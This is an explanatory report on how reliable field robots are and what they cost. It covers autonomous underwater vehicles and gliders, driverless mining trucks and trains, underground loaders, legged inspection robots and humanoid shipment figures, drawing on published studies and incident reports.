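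Two of the seven were missions in which Autosub hit the seabed while following its contours. Without them, the rate of loss was almost constant at about one per 589 km. The team used this rate for a 2001 campaign in the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where Autosub would travel 275 km under sea ice and icebergs in deep water. The predicted chance of surviving all ten missions was 64%. Autosub survived, but it struck the side of an iceberg at a depth of 150 metres.

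A single campaign cannot confirm or refute a prediction of 64%. The researchers acknowledged that the estimate also depends on their opinion of which faults would have been fatal.

### The loss of Autosub2

A later version, Autosub2, was lost on 16 February 2005 under Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf (the floating edge of an ice sheet). It was beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 km from open water (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007, *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*).

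Nobody could recover Autosub2 to examine it. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, concluded that a technical failure had caused the loss, with an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. An abort makes an AUV drop a weight and float upward. This can save the vehicle in open water, where people can find it at the surface, but under an ice shelf it would leave the vehicle pressed against the ice.

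The inquiry also estimated where the fault had originated:

| Origin | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These percentages are expert judgements about one unseen failure, but they give a 77% probability that the fault came from building or servicing the vehicle. The inquiry particularly highlighted electrical connectors and wiring, since an AUV has many connections and places where water can leak in. Each time someone opens a robot for maintenance, they may introduce a new fault.

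Strutt accepted that the team had followed sound engineering practice, but called its lack of formal procedures for assessing reliability and risk a major management weakness. Critics had also objected that earlier estimates of the chance of loss relied on one vehicle and on an expert close to the development team. Griffiths and Trembanis then proposed a more formal way to estimate the chance of losing the next vehicle, Autosub3. They would give a wider group of specialists the full list of its faults and ask how likely each was to cause a loss in coastal water, in open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

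The independent loss figures they found varied widely. The manufacturer Hydroid believed that none of its roughly 150 AUVs had been lost. By contrast, eight of the first ten Seagliders, an early type of underwater glider, were lost during development and early use, followed by two of the next twelve. These figures came from personal communications and do not include the number or length of missions, so they cannot be used to calculate a loss rate.

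Ice shelves remain dangerous for newer AUVs. Ran, a seven-metre vehicle belonging to the University of Gothenburg, had collected the first data from beneath the Thwaites ice shelf in Antarctica. In February 2024 it did not appear at its meeting point after the last planned dive of an expedition. University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* reports that a search with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. Ran's research programme, the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, believes the vehicle is still under the nearby Dotson Ice Shelf.

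Other missions under the same ice have succeeded. Autosub Long Range, a later Autosub vehicle, travelled more than 40 km beneath Dotson, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Understanding Ice Loss*. The University of Gothenburg plans to replace Ran with a vehicle that has better navigation, decision-support and safety systems. These could help an AUV avoid obstacles or find its way out, but no one could repair it under the ice.

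### Underwater gliders

An underwater glider pumps oil in and out of an external bladder to change its buoyancy, and its wings turn the slow rise and fall into forward motion at about 1 km an hour. Moving this way, without a propeller, uses so little energy that a glider can work for months. It surfaces every few hours to send data by satellite and receive new commands.

Two studies reached very different conclusions about glider reliability. Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, collected records from 12 European laboratories that had bought their gliders from manufacturers. Rudnick, Davis and Sherman (2016), in *Spray Underwater Glider Operations*, replied with the record of Spray, a glider they had developed and mostly operated themselves.

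| | Brito and colleagues | Rudnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 205 | 297 |
| Total time at sea | about 16 years | 77 years |
| Gliders lost | 10 | 9 |
| Time at sea per loss | 1.6 years | 8.6 years |
| Chance of completing a long mission | about 50% for 90 days (deep gliders) | 83% for 100 days |

The figures in the last row are based on different definitions. Brito and colleagues counted all 63 missions that a technical problem ended early. Rudnick and colleagues counted 49 "critical" problems, which included some that did not stop the mission but excluded faulty sensors and severe fouling by marine life. They also left out missions shorter than five days. Most of those were deliberate tests, but 28 had ended early because something seemed wrong.

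Even with all 28 added to the critical problems, Spray would have had about one critical problem per year at sea, compared with one aborted mission every three months in the European record. Location explains part of the gap in losses, since five of the ten European gliders disappeared in polar waters, where emergency recovery is difficult. Without those five losses, the European loss rate would still be more than twice Spray's.

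Operators' experience probably explains much of the remaining difference. Spray's developers knew the machine well and could change its design when they found a weakness. They lost six gliders in the first half of the fleet's time at sea and three in the second. Spray may also be a better design, as its developers suggest, but the two studies cannot separate the effect of the design from that of its users' skill.

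Leaks caused 15 failures in the European record, more than any other fault. Power or battery faults caused nine, and buoyancy pumps caused six. Fourteen of the leaks were in Slocum gliders. Users opened Slocums more often than Seagliders, which usually went back to the manufacturer for service. Brito and colleagues suspected that opening the gliders disturbed their rubber seals. The difference in leaks between the two gliders could be due to chance, but the explanation fits the Autosub2 inquiry's concern about assembly and maintenance.

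The Spray team also showed that a fleet of gliders can be more dependable than any one glider. It kept gliders on three routes off California and achieved 97% of the intended coverage from 2009 to 2014. Yet even with Spray's improved reliability after October 2011, the chance of completing four 100-day missions in a row without a critical problem was only 57%. The team achieved high coverage by swapping gliders, which required at least two for each route, one in the water and another in the laboratory, where staff replaced the batteries, adjusted the buoyancy, calibrated the compass and checked the sensors.

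Much of this work was cheap by offshore standards. A Spray weighs about 50 kg, so people can launch it from an inflatable boat instead of a research ship. The crews worked close to land, and local contacts provided boats and workspace. A remote site adds travel and shipping costs, and a heavier robot would need a larger vessel for every swap.

Where replacements cannot be sent, the alternative is to deploy many gliders at once. Brito and colleagues calculated that ten deep gliders would be needed for a 95% chance that at least one would still be working after 180 days. For 360 days, two successive groups of ten would give a 92% chance. With shorter missions, a fleet of eight, deployed four at a time and replaced every 25 days, would give a 93% chance of unbroken coverage over the same 360 days, but people would have to launch gliders 56 times instead of 20.

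Better reliability greatly reduces this labour. In an array of ten gliders that each have a 50% chance of lasting 90 days, operators should expect about seven replacements in that time. Raising the chance to 90% reduces the expected number to one.

### Working without a ship or an offshore crew

A support ship can cost several times as much as an ROV and its crew, so engineers have tried to make the robot less dependent on the ship. One approach is to leave the vehicle on the seabed, where a docking station can supply power and a data link. Another is to replace the large ship with a smaller vessel that carries few people or none. In both cases, pilots can work from land and steer by live video, because a link to the North Sea has little delay compared with one to a Mars rover.

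Oceaneering opened its first onshore control centre in Norway in 2015 and later added more in the United States, Brazil and Britain. By the end of 2025 its fleet included Liberty, a battery-powered ROV that can work without a dedicated ship on standby. Freedom, a hybrid of an ROV and an AUV, can carry out inspections, maintenance and repairs without a pilot controlling the whole operation, though a pilot may still control the difficult parts. The company's survey business also uses autonomous surface vessels. Oceaneering expected defence customers to increase demand in 2026 for AUVs and for resident systems, which stay underwater between jobs.

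These systems change different parts of the job:

| Task | ROV on a ship, piloted from land | ROV left on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and watching | Moves ashore | Moves ashore, with some of it automated |
| Pilots' travel and accommodation at sea | Disappears | Disappears |
| Holding a ship above the job | Stays offshore | Disappears during the job |
| Launch and recovery | Stays offshore | Stays offshore but happens less often |
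| Cleaning and repair | Stays on deck | Waits until a ship retrieves the vehicle |

Moving ROV pilots ashore saves flights and beds on the ship, and one team could serve several sites as jobs start and finish, but it does not remove the hours spent steering. Pilots used to maintain the ROV as well, and a pilot ashore cannot replace a leaking hose on deck. The ship therefore still needs technicians, or sailors trained to do their work, unless the ROV can run for long periods without attention.

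An uncrewed surface vessel has no one aboard to launch the ROV or make repairs. Its winch, engines and lifting gear must work unattended in salt water, and a failure in any of them can strand the ROV. A smaller vessel may also have to wait for calmer weather.

The saving from keeping a vehicle on the seabed depends on how often a ship has to fetch it. Suppose each failure requires three days of ship time at $50,000 a day, or $150,000, and the vehicle has useful work on one day in ten. If it fails every 100 days, ship call-outs cost $15,000 per working day, compared with $50,000 for a ship that stays throughout each job. If it fails every 20 days, they cost $75,000. The two methods cost the same at one failure every 30 days, before counting the docking station or planned servicing.

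An ROV with 99% uptime and four-hour deck repairs runs for an average of 396 hours between failures, which is less than 30 days (720 hours). Under these assumptions, leaving it on the seabed would cost more than keeping the ship. A resident vehicle might last longer because it is idle most of the time, although corrosion and marine growth continue even then. Residency is more attractive at busy sites, where the same call-outs are spread over more working days.

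Published figures do not yet show how often these newer systems need rescue. Oceaneering combines all 250 ROVs in its utilisation statistics, so a battery-powered vehicle on the seabed counts the same as one beneath a fully crewed ship. Ships also remain important to the company's growth. Oceaneering attributed its Subsea Robotics division's higher revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to higher ROV day rates and more survey work after its vessel *Ocean Intervention II* began operating.

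## Driverless trucks, trains and loaders in mines

A mine owner, unlike the operator of an underwater vehicle, can rebuild much of the workplace to suit a machine. Mining companies have done so on a large scale, and thousands of driverless trucks now haul ore and waste rock. Rio Tinto, an iron ore producer, was one of the earliest users and began trials in 2008 in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia.

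### How driverless haulage works

Surveyors map the haul roads, intersections, loading areas and dumps, and the mine's staff turn the survey into a virtual model. Each truck uses satellite positioning to find its place in the model. A central dispatch system gives the truck a destination and reserves a stretch of road ahead, which other driverless trucks may not enter until it has passed. The truck stops if its radar or laser sensors detect an obstacle, and someone in a control room then decides what to do.

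People still work alongside the driverless trucks. An operator usually sits in the excavator that fills them, and people drive water carts, graders and light vehicles on the same roads. Each of these vehicles carries a radio and a positioning unit so the system can keep the trucks out of a "safety bubble" around it. If a vehicle loses contact, the system can no longer place the bubble accurately, and nearby trucks stop.

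The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice, shows how much a site has to change for driverless trucks. Road surfaces, gradients and turning circles must suit the trucks. Planners have to control every entrance to the driverless area, put up signs, and place fuel stations, crushers, workshops and meal rooms so that people rarely cross the trucks' path. The code suggests building separate roads for light vehicles. It also calls for a dependable wireless network, rules for recovering a broken-down truck, and tests after each repair before a truck returns to driverless work.

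The Department of Mines and Petroleum warns that automation is not a "plug and play" system and may not suit some sites. The benefits are clearest in large mines that move huge volumes of similar material, but mines with geologically complex deposits may be difficult to automate.

### The size of the fleets

By July 2025 the world had 3,832 driverless haul trucks, 84% more than a year earlier, according to GlobalData figures in Mining Technology.

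| | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 |
| Australia | 927 | 1,024 |
| Rest of the world | 591 | 718 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 |

China accounted for 87% of the year's growth. The Chinese companies China Energy and Guanghui Energy had the largest fleets, with 509 and 420 trucks, followed by BHP with 360 and Rio Tinto with 305. Fortescue, an Australian iron ore producer with a smaller fleet, had arranged to buy 360 battery-electric driverless trucks between 2025 and 2030. Many Chinese mines use much smaller trucks than Australian mines do, so these counts probably overstate China's share of the rock moved.

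The counts are also less precise than they look. S&P Global (2023), also using GlobalData figures, put Australia's fleet at 975 in May 2023. The fleet is unlikely to have shrunk to 927 a year later during an expansion, so the coverage or definitions may have changed. The forecasts are even less reliable. Mining Technology expected close to 5,000 trucks worldwide by the end of 2030, but at the previous year's pace the total would have passed 5,000 by spring 2026. It also expected Chinese coal miners to have 500 trucks by 2027, fewer than China Energy already had.

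Driverless truck fleets have continued to grow in 2026. The trade publication Skillings reports that Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in the largest size class, and that the Chinese supplier EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks. The magazine MINE reports that more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara are now driverless. All 41 trucks at BHP's South Flank mine are driverless, and the Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks, a mix of Caterpillar and Hitachi models, in late 2025.

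### Rio Tinto's figures on hours and costs

The most widely repeated evidence of savings comes from Rio Tinto itself. In early results, the company said its driverless trucks were 12% more productive than its manned fleet and had cut the cost of loading and hauling by 13%, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto IT investment unlocks cost, productivity gains*. For 2016, it claimed 1,000 extra operating hours per truck and a 15% lower cost than conventional trucks, according to Mining Magazine. For 2017, it estimated about 700 extra hours and unit costs again around 15% lower.

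The trucks could run the extra hours without being any more reliable. Suppose a truck works two 12-hour shifts a day, and each driver stops it for an hour in total for meals and the handover. Removing those stops would add 730 hours a year. Rio Tinto's figures are therefore little evidence about mean time between failures (MTBF). A truck that runs for more hours will also need more servicing each year.

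The cost saving is harder to assess. The driverless and conventional trucks may have worked on different routes, and a company has good reason to automate its easiest routes first. The result also depends on whether the company counts the control room, wireless network and extra surveying as costs of the driverless fleet. Skillings describes the 700 hours and 15% as historical and site-specific. Still, the rapid spread of the trucks suggests that mine owners expect them to save money. The saving is modest because mines still have to pay for fuel, tyres, repairs and excavators.

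### The driverless railway

Rio Tinto also runs a driverless railway, AutoHaul, whose 2.4 km trains carry ore from 16 Pilbara mines to ports over about 1,700 km of track. The company announced the project in 2012 at a price of $518 million and planned to finish by 2014, but the first driverless train did not run until 10 July 2018. By then the approved budget had risen 81% to $940 million, as iTnews' *Rio Tinto's robot train budget soars above $1bn* reported.

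Engineering News' *World’s biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains* reports that the head of Rio Tinto's iron ore business blamed the delay in automating its trains on underestimating the mechanical work and on the need to introduce software upgrades carefully. The company had to fit new brakes to 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons while the railway was running at full capacity. It then installed a new signalling system on top of the old one. In 2016 BHP and Fortescue said they had no plans for driverless trains.

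Jackson, writing in Railway Gazette International in 2019, describes the trackside equipment that replaced the driver's sight and hearing. Detectors monitor trains for overheated axle bearings, hot wheels and dragging parts. If a bearing is hot, the train slows to 40 km/h until it reaches the next stopping point. Level crossings have cameras and obstacle detectors, and the control system stops an approaching train if the crossing is blocked. Controllers in Perth can then look at the crossing before letting the train continue.

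By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trains could run without a driver. People still drove every train at the ports and in the coastal yards, took trains through the loading stations at two mines, and drove the extra locomotives that help push trains up steep slopes near three other mines. Rio Tinto also moved some drivers into "rapid response" teams, stationed around the network to inspect stopped trains, make minor repairs or drive the trains back. The 90% figure is the share of trains with the equipment, not the reduction in the number of people the railway needs.

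The railway's savings probably come more from extra capacity than from wages. Engineering News quoted an analyst who put rail costs at about $2 a tonne, or roughly $660 million a year for 330 million tonnes. If automation cut those costs by a tenth, the savings would take 14 years to repay the $940 million investment. But the company also expected to gain two hours of running time per train per day by eliminating stops to change drivers. Across 57 trains, that equals almost five more trains running around the clock.

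Extra rail capacity can be worth a lot to a mine that is waiting for trains. According to Mining Technology, the delay to AutoHaul contributed to Rio Tinto cutting its 2017 output forecast from 350 million tonnes to between 330 and 340 million. At an assumed margin of $30 a tonne, the lost output would be worth $300 million to $600 million a year. This estimate also assumes the railway was the only bottleneck, but it helps explain why a Rio Tinto manager told Jackson the payback was "very attractive" despite the overrun.

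Driverless trains also have more consistent journey times. On a section that takes about 25 minutes, human drivers' times typically varied by five minutes either way, compared with 30 seconds for the automatic system. Controllers can therefore plan more precisely where trains will pass each other on single track.

### Loaders underground

A load-haul-dump machine (LHD) scoops up blasted ore in a tunnel, carries it to a shaft and dumps it in. Satellite signals do not reach underground, so a driverless loader has to navigate another way, such as by scanning the tunnel walls with a laser. In semi-automatic operation, the machine usually drives and dumps by itself, while a remote operator controls the loading because each pile of broken rock is different.

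Researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden have compared manual and automated loaders for more than a decade. Anna Gustafson's thesis, *Dependability assurance for automatic load haul dump machines*, combined operating and maintenance data to find out why loaders stopped:

| Cause | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Operating environment, such as oversized boulders and road maintenance | 75% |
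| The machine | 21.5% |
| The automation system installed in the mine | 3.5% |

If machine faults fell by half, the loaders would still stop about 89% as often. The percentages are based on the number of stops, not the hours lost. A boulder may block a loader for a few minutes, while a broken transmission may keep it in the workshop for days.

A boulder can stop a loader for longer when nobody is nearby to clear it. Gustafson, Schunnesson and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of the operating environment on manual and automated load-haul-dump machines*, argue that the surroundings matter even more for automated loaders because automation has removed the people who would have solved such problems on the spot. Maintenance staff may also be unavailable at short notice, so the thesis recommends relying more on planned maintenance and less on repairs after a breakdown.

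*Reliability Analysis and Comparison Between Automatic and Manual Load Haul Dump Machines* (Gustafson, Schunnesson and Kumar, 2015) found that the manual machine at a Swedish mine was more reliable than the automatic one, particularly in the transmission. This may be because a driver can notice a rough gear change and adapt, but a study of one mine cannot establish the cause. In Gustafson's thesis, different failures were common in each type of machine, but mechanics took the same kinds of action on both. Maintenance cost per tonne was almost the same.

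Muhammad Tariq's more recent analysis of about 1.4 million loading cycles at the Kiruna iron ore mine in northern Sweden also found that neither manual nor semi-autonomous loaders were consistently more productive, according to Luleå University of Technology's *Automation is changing more than just mining machines* (2026). *Comparison of cycle times for manual and semi-autonomous load haul dump (LHD)* (Tariq, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) found that manual loaders completed their cycles faster in 57% of the areas compared, and semi-autonomous ones in the other 43%.

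Tariq (2024), in *LHD operations in sublevel caving mines*, found that manual loaders carried an average of 0.34 tonnes more per trip than automated ones, about 2% of a 15-to-20-tonne load. This comparison is stronger than most because it used only data from places where both types of machine had worked, down to the same tunnel and shaft. However, the comparison does not count the hours an automated loader can work after blasting, when fumes keep people out of the tunnels. A mine could therefore benefit from automation even if each trip took slightly longer.

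### The people who remain

Driverless trucks mainly eliminate drivers' jobs. A truck that runs around the clock needs a driver for 8,760 hours a year, so it takes between four and five drivers working 2,000 hours each. Mine owners rarely publish how many people support each driverless truck, so the table below uses assumed figures for an invented mine with 40 trucks to show how total staffing might change. Each figure is the number of people on duty at any moment.

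| Job | With drivers | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 40 | 0 |
| Dispatchers and controllers | 1 | 2 |
| Field staff who recover stopped trucks | 0 | 2 |
| Virtual model and wireless network | 0 | 2 |
| Excavator operators | 6 | 6 |
| Road crews and water carts | 8 | 9 |
| Truck repair, tyres and fuel | 16 | 16 |
| Total on duty | 71 | 37 |
| Employees per truck | 7.8 | 4.1 |

In this example, automating every truck removes 48% of the jobs. Halving the repair crew in the calculation raises the reduction only to 54%. A mine where the trucks stop often would need more field staff, and one with longer routes would need more trucks for each excavator.

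Much of the new work is keeping the virtual mine consistent with the real one. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), based on interviews with 25 employees at a Western Australian mine, describes people building the virtual model, clearing objects the trucks have detected and calling trucks in to be loaded. A controller can sometimes cover several machines. At Rio Tinto's centre in Perth, one person can plan the work of up to eight drilling rigs at different mines, according to Skillings.

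Tyre changing, refuelling, road repair and most mechanical work still need people on site. Some of this work may increase, because a rock that a driver would steer around can stop a driverless truck until someone moves it. Automation reduces travel, however. AutoHaul eliminated almost 1.5 million km a year of driving train crews to and from their trains, according to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*.

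Job losses can also come more slowly than the technology. Rio Tinto said it did not expect AutoHaul to cause any redundancies in 2019, although Credit Suisse had estimated in 2013 that the system could eventually halve the wage bill for drivers. A company can reassign drivers and leave posts empty as people retire.

In a doctoral thesis described by Luleå University of Technology (2026), Erik Lund found that operators are becoming "more central" as they move from driving machines to monitoring a whole system and stepping in when needed. He warns that the work may also become more rule-bound and less social. His finding is consistent with a fall in the number of jobs, since operators can become more central even as a mine employs fewer of them.

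### How the systems fail

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, examined 998 safety incidents involving haul trucks at a mine in Western Australia. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about a tenth fewer. The most common hazard for trucks with drivers was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects lying on it.

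The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) reports a much larger improvement. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, also in Western Australia, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the mine may have contributed. Pascoe and colleagues compared driverless and human-driven trucks directly, but sensors may record minor events that a driver would never report. Neither rate measures how serious the incidents were.

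*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's mine safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A controller sent the truck through an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of the water cart, coming the other way, did not expect the truck to turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and caused the driver minor injuries.

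A display in the water cart could show the truck's path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The regulator attributed the crash to poor procedures for planning and assigning roads. Better obstacle detection might have made the crash less severe, but the mine could have prevented it with a few markers.

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286*, which the regulator approved in May 2021, describes a near miss that began when a communications trailer failed. Two driverless trucks stopped, only because manned vehicles nearby had lost their network connection. The trucks themselves were still connected, but everyone assumed they had lost contact, and the mine sent two operators to drive them away by hand.

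As the operators were about to board, staff deactivated the last of those vehicles in the control system. This removed the safety bubble that was holding the trucks, so they sounded their horns twice and drove off. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. Neither had noticed the lights that showed which mode the trucks were in. DMIRS also criticised the network's limited backup and the ability of staff to override a critical safety function.

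A restart after a communications failure also led to a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, where a driverless truck reversed into a manned excavator. The inspectorate told mines to review their start-up procedures and said the incident did not involve an equipment defect, according to Australia's Mining Monthly.

AutoHaul's most prominent accident also happened during a recovery. On 13 May 2024, a train sent to fetch a disabled ore train ran into it about 80 km from Karratha, according to QMEB's *Two driverless heavy vehicles crash within weeks*. The miners' union claimed someone had sent an override command to the wrong train. Rio Tinto said its reviews had left it confident in the system and its procedures, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*. If the union is right, the automation was working normally until people began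 dealing with a breakdown.

Even with a correct plan, a driverless truck can lose control in bad weather. At Jimblebar in 2019, an empty driverless truck lost traction as a storm passed through and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. A human driver could also have skidded, but might have slowed down on seeing the rain.

These accounts cover only the most serious incidents. Under the 2015 code, a mine must report a driverless truck that fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start. This rule is sensible for a safety regulator, because a truck that parks itself and waits for help is usually safe. However, incident reports cannot be used to estimate the mean time between interventions (MTBI), because they leave out most of the occasions when a truck only needs someone to get it moving.

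### Whether a prepared mine is still unstructured

A haul road for driverless trucks is a structured environment, because people build it to suit the trucks, and AutoHaul's rail track is even more structured. The rock pile in front of an underground loader is still unstructured, which may be why people so often control the loading. Rain, spilled rocks and soft ground can make even the best-prepared road somewhat disordered.

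A mine needs continual preparation because its layout keeps changing. Crews blast and dig away the ground, move the dumps and build new roads, and each change requires a new survey, an updated model and often new signs. Before the water cart collision, staff had changed the model but not the road. The success of driverless trucks is therefore good evidence that machines can do heavy outdoor work where people keep the site in order, but much weaker evidence that they can do it on sites nobody maintains for them.

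A large mine can afford the preparation because it spreads the cost over many trucks. Suppose the control room, network and extra surveying cost $10 million a year, and each driver costs $150,000. Replacing the drivers of one truck saves about $660,000, so the mine needs at least 16 trucks for wage savings alone to cover the cost of the system. Cheaper systems would lower that threshold. The building materials company Heidelberg Materials has agreed to use driverless technology from Pronto AI on more than 100 trucks at sites around the world, many of them probably far smaller than a Pilbara iron ore mine.

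## Legged inspection robots and humanoids

Makers of legged robots try to build machines that can handle a site as it is, by climbing stairs or stepping over branches, whereas mining companies adapt the site to suit the machine. Humanoids also have arms and a body shape meant for places designed for people. Judging by public records, newer legged robots seem to break down less often than the rescue robots of the early 2000s, but the records cover too few hours to prove it. Humanoid makers have far more operating hours but publish almost nothing about failures.

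### An indoor baseline from 2015

The STRANDS robots had wheels and worked indoors, so they faced an easier task than most machines in this field. Between 2014 and 2015 they spent 104 days in an English office and a Viennese care home. Their longest run was 28 days, but the averages give a better idea of how quickly they improved:

| Year | Runs | Mean length of a run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
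| 2014 | 36 | 28 hours | 7 days |
| 2015 | 7 | 214 hours | 28 days |

Most of the 2014 failures were crashes and deadlocks in the team's own software. The engineers then made crashed programs restart automatically and tested the system more thoroughly. In 2015, faults in their own software ended only two of the seven runs. Another ended when a decorator switched the robot off, and the remaining four ended because of faults in hardware or in software the team had not written.

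A run ended only when the robot failed permanently or needed expert help that it had not requested. Help from passers-by did not end a run. If something pressed the robot's bumper, a safety switch cut the motors, and the robot asked people nearby to push it clear. *The STRANDS Project* lists 177 successful recoveries of this kind in 2015, or almost three a day. In an empty building, the first pressed bumper could have ended the run. The 28-day record therefore shows how long the robot could go without an engineer when other people were around to help.

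### Spot's inspection rounds

In 2023 a Spot robot spent 49 days at the Oxfordshire test facility running AutoInspect, the inspection software described earlier. The reported mean time between interventions (MTBI) was 78 hours, excluding 12 minor interventions. However, the other 13 interventions over 49 days average one per 90 hours, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Spot made two rounds each weekday, plus extra ones for visitors. A scheduled round took about 11 minutes and passed nine inspection points, where the robot took pictures and measured temperature and humidity. Staniaszek and colleagues report that 673 of 730 inspection tasks (92%) succeeded.

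Nearly all the serious problems were in software. People had to tell the robot where it was, or restart its navigation, its camera driver or the whole system. During the later deployment at the JET fusion reactor, one bug caused five of the six serious or fatal interventions. The bug sometimes made a program shut down everything else when an operator reconnected. The team suspects the same bug caused three of the four fatal interventions at the test facility, so fixing it might have prevented eight of the nine fatal interventions across both sites.

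None of the reported causes was a broken leg or motor, even though Spot walked 28.6 km in the two deployments. This is encouraging, but the walking took only 32.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, a robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 11 hours would have a 5% chance of walking that long without a breakdown. The two deployments are therefore too short to rule out an MTBF within the 6-to-20-hour range of the early rescue robots.

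### Legged robots in forests

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* describes 16 missions in which ANYmal, a 50 kg four-legged robot, mapped and measured trees in Finland, Switzerland and Britain. The robot navigated autonomously for more than 80% of the distance and 90% of the time. The missions add up to 67 interventions in 2.8 hours and 4.1 km, an average of one every two and a half minutes, though three missions needed none.

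Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds. The safety operator usually stepped in because the planning software could not find a path or was making little progress. Some obstacles, such as bog holes and very dense undergrowth, would have been impossible to anticipate with a laser scanner or camera.

Vegetation seems to have greatly affected how often the robot needed intervention. In a British oak plantation in February, it needed one intervention per 83 metres. In a mixed British wood in June, it needed one per 33 metres, even though the researchers had moved to a plot with shorter undergrowth. The sites and some of the software also differed, so the season may not explain the whole gap. Leaves and grass can look like solid ground to a sensor, and in the June undergrowth, a walking controller that did not use the robot's view of the terrain worked better than the one the team had used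 before.

The researchers were satisfied with ANYmal's hardware. Its sealed, rugged body made them confident enough to use it in mud and wet vegetation, though they thought longer legs and different feet would help. A battery lasts about 90 minutes. They estimated the robot could survey up to three hectares on one charge, but their largest mission covered just under one hectare.

### Why these are not failure rates

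The table compares the robots in both calendar time and working time:

| Robot | Event counted | Mean interval in calendar time | Mean interval in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, 2015 | End of a run | 214 hours | Not published |
| Spot, test facility | Serious or fatal intervention | 90 hours (reported as 78) | 1 hour |
| Spot, JET | Serious or fatal intervention | 140 hours | 3.3 hours |
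| ANYmal, forests | Any command from the safety operator | Not applicable | 2.5 minutes |

None of these figures is a mean time between failures (MTBF). Steering ANYmal around a bush counts as an intervention even though nothing has broken, so all 67 interventions could have happened to a robot in perfect condition. Calendar time includes hours on the charging dock, when the joints hardly wear. The intervention count also depends on the operator, since a nervous one will step in sooner.

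The time between interventions was far shorter in the forests (two and a half minutes) than at JET (three hours), even allowing for the looser definition of an intervention in the forests. Much of the difference probably comes from the environment. At JET, Spot followed a map of the reactor hall that people had made for it, with set inspection points and a dock, while ANYmal had to cross forest ground it had never seen.

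### Counting humanoids

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three of the counts below. The others come from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

| Source of the count | Robots | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
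| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 | China |

Different definitions may explain some of the spread. The Chinese maker Unitree announced in August that it had built about 18,000 humanoids in total, excluding models with wheels, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Other counts may include wheeled models. China's share also varies, from 78% in IDC's figures to more than 97% in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). TechNode's figure is for Chinese makers, whereas IDC may be counting robots delivered to customers in China.

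All the counts show shipments growing very quickly. IDC puts the increase over the first half of 2025 at 432%, and Counterpoint at close to 300%. Forecasters who expect robots to soon replace physical labour rely partly on such production figures.

Shipments are a poor measure of useful work, because buyers may want humanoids for research, entertainment or trials. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows a robot from AgiBot, the largest maker by IDC's count, performing a tea ceremony at a theme park. 廖 reports that leading manufacturers are using robots on trial factory lines. Battery life also limits how long a humanoid can work. Unitree advertises about two hours per charge for its best-selling humanoid, the G1, so an eight-hour shift would need four charges or battery swaps.

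Dividing AgiBot's revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 by the 9,700 humanoids it says it shipped gives about $31,000 per robot. The average price is probably lower, because some of the revenue must come from other products and services. A laboratory or theme park can afford a humanoid at this price, though the robot would not pay for itself in a warehouse.

### What Digit has done

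Agility, an American company, has disclosed more about its finances than most humanoid makers because it went public in November 2026. Its robot, Digit, mainly picks up and moves plastic totes. Agility reported in its filing that Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). That equals about 16 robots working two shifts a day for a year.

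At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, Digit takes totes from wheeled robots and places them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that, according to GXO, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes. At an assumed pace of 120 totes an hour, that is about 830 hours of work, or five months for one robot working a single shift a day. The work is for a paying customer, but it is small in scale and takes place in a structured environment, where the totes are made for handling and other machines bring them to Digit.

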